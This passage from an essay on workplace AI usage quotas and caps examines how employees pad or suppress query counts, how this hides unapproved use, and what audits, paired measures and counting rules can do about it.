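Within months many employers were pushing the count down instead. In June, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting staff use of AI because of the cost. In August, Microsoft told its engineers that tokenmaxxing wasn't the aim and introduced limits, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis interviewed more than 50 companies and found that most had a hard cap on AI use.

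Usage caps introduce the causal variant of Goodhart's law. After a cap, a lower count could mean that staff have stopped wasting tokens, given up useful work, or moved to personal accounts their employer can't see. Meta's counts for March and July are hard to compare because staff were competing to use more in March and holding back in July.

### The case for usage targets

Employers can reasonably argue that people are slow to try new tools. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, though he also thought Amazon's leaderboard sounded unhealthy. The medical-device company's experience supports his point about incentives, since fewer than 15 per cent of staff took up the assistant in a month when it was simply made available. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argues that there should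 be no limit on token spending, because his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is, he says, five to ten times as productive.

Bosworth's example is weak evidence for a target, since he chose the engineer for being good. Luria's argument is better, but it justifies a quota much lower than 200 queries a month. An employee who has never used the assistant needs a reason to send the first few queries and find out whether it helps. After that, a high quota mostly affects people who have found the assistant unhelpful or don't need it that often. Even employees who had tried the assistant voluntarily in March cut their padding when the quota fell.

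A low, short-lived usage target may therefore be worth setting even if some people pad their counts. The employer should treat counts from that period as a record of how people responded to the target, and wait until the target ends to collect a baseline.

### How gaming weakens an early warning

Padding a usage count with pointless queries raises the baseline, and it can also hide drift completely. Any query counts toward a quota, so an employee who finds an unapproved use for the system can send fewer pointless queries and still reach the target. If a department has a quota of 10,000 queries a month, its count can stay at 10,000 while unapproved queries replace the padding.

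| Queries per month | January, with quota | June, with quota | December, after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved work | 6,700 | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| Unapproved purpose | 200 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Padding | 3,100 | 2,100 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Unapproved use has grown tenfold over the year, while the total has stayed level and then fallen. A manager who saw only the total would conclude that people were using the system less, and might relax the rules. The fall also makes the year's counts an unreliable baseline for the following year, because part of the earlier total was never real demand.

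Padding also causes false alarms. At the medical-device company, daily use more than doubled towards the end of each month. An operator who compared each day with an average day would get a false alarm before every deadline. If she raised the alarm threshold to avoid this, she would miss smaller changes in the middle of the month. An account that runs agents on pointless tasks overnight could look like one that is copying a model's answers.

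Counts taken under a quota are just as misleading for someone trying to measure dependence. The medical staff dropped 30 per cent of their queries once the rule allowed it, so a high and steady count under a quota doesn't show that people couldn't give up the habit.

Gaming that lowers the count mainly makes misuse and scope creep harder to find. When employees move their use to personal accounts, the employer has no record of it to examine, whereas an investigator can still examine padded use later.

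### Defences and their costs

#### Paired measures

An operator can compare the count with another number that should move with it. In its guidance, Amazon asks managers to check whether the output of the top tenth of AI users has grown to match their use. A software company of about 2,000 people told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that it reports spending and results together every month and investigates when spending rises but results don't. Comparing two numbers also helps detect artificially low counts. If the housing officer asks for ten letters in one prompt, the number of queries falls but the tokens per query rise.

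It is hard to find a good second measure to pair with the count. Terkowitz explains that Amazon turned to token counts because long-term results arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Quicker measures of output, such as lines of code, are as easy to pad as token counts. Spending is also an unreliable measure of use, since the software company cut its costs by 30 per cent just by changing the default model.

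#### Sampled audits

Reading a random sample of queries is the most direct way to estimate padding. A sample of 100 from the medical-device company under its first quota would usually have put the padded share between 22 and 40 per cent, which is precise enough to show that something was wrong. The operator can then correct the count:

real use = total queries × (1 − padded share)

If 31 per cent of 10,000 queries are padding, real use is about 6,900 queries. The sample would also show use for unapproved purposes, which can't be seen from the corrected total.

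To catch padding, someone has to read what staff typed, and staff who know this may stop asking the assistant about anything sensitive. They may also pad more carefully, by inventing questions about a real product instead of repeating the same one. Invented questions take longer to write, but a reviewer is much less likely to catch them. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, avoids some of these problems by asking its heaviest users what they are working on. This takes little effort and is a little embarrassing for anyone who has no work to show, but the company can't use it to find people who are keeping their counts low.

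#### Written counting rules

A better counting rule can prevent the easiest tricks. The medical-device company could have ignored exact repeats, and the council could count letters instead of prompts. Amazon has adopted a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, not the raw number of tokens.

But once a rule is published, people can work out how to get round it. Staff could defeat a ban on repeats by changing one word. Someone would also have to decide which code is useful. After each new rule, the operator can't compare new figures with earlier ones unless she recounts the earlier months in the same way, which requires detailed records.

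#### An independent counter

A count is more reliable when the person keeping it gains nothing from its size. An employer can check a department's own figures against the supplier's invoice. If the department recorded 6,000 queries and the supplier billed for 10,000, 4,000 went through a route the department didn't count.

This catches omissions but not padding, because padding consists of real queries, even if they are pointless. AI suppliers often charge by the token, so they have little reason to complain when customers waste tokens. A separate auditor would avoid that conflict of interest, but would cost money, need access to the records, and still be unable to count what employees do on their own phones.

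#### Counts kept out of performance reviews

The simplest defence is to remove the reason for gaming. Amazon tried this by telling staff that token counts wouldn't affect reviews, but some didn't believe it. An employer would be more convincing if managers couldn't see individual counts. The security team could keep them, since it needs them to find stolen accounts and misuse. Managers could receive totals for whole departments. They would lose an easy way to notice who needs training, and the employer would lose the push towards adoption it wanted from a target.

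Shopify celebrated its top token users in 2025 but later renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also has "circuit breakers" that can cut off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day. The employee can restore access if the jump was deliberate. According to Gergely, this has caught agents running out of control and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. Employees have no reason to inflate a count used this way, and they lose only a few minutes to a false alarm. However, the circuit breakers only react to sudden jumps, so an employee whose use grew slightly every week might never trigger them.
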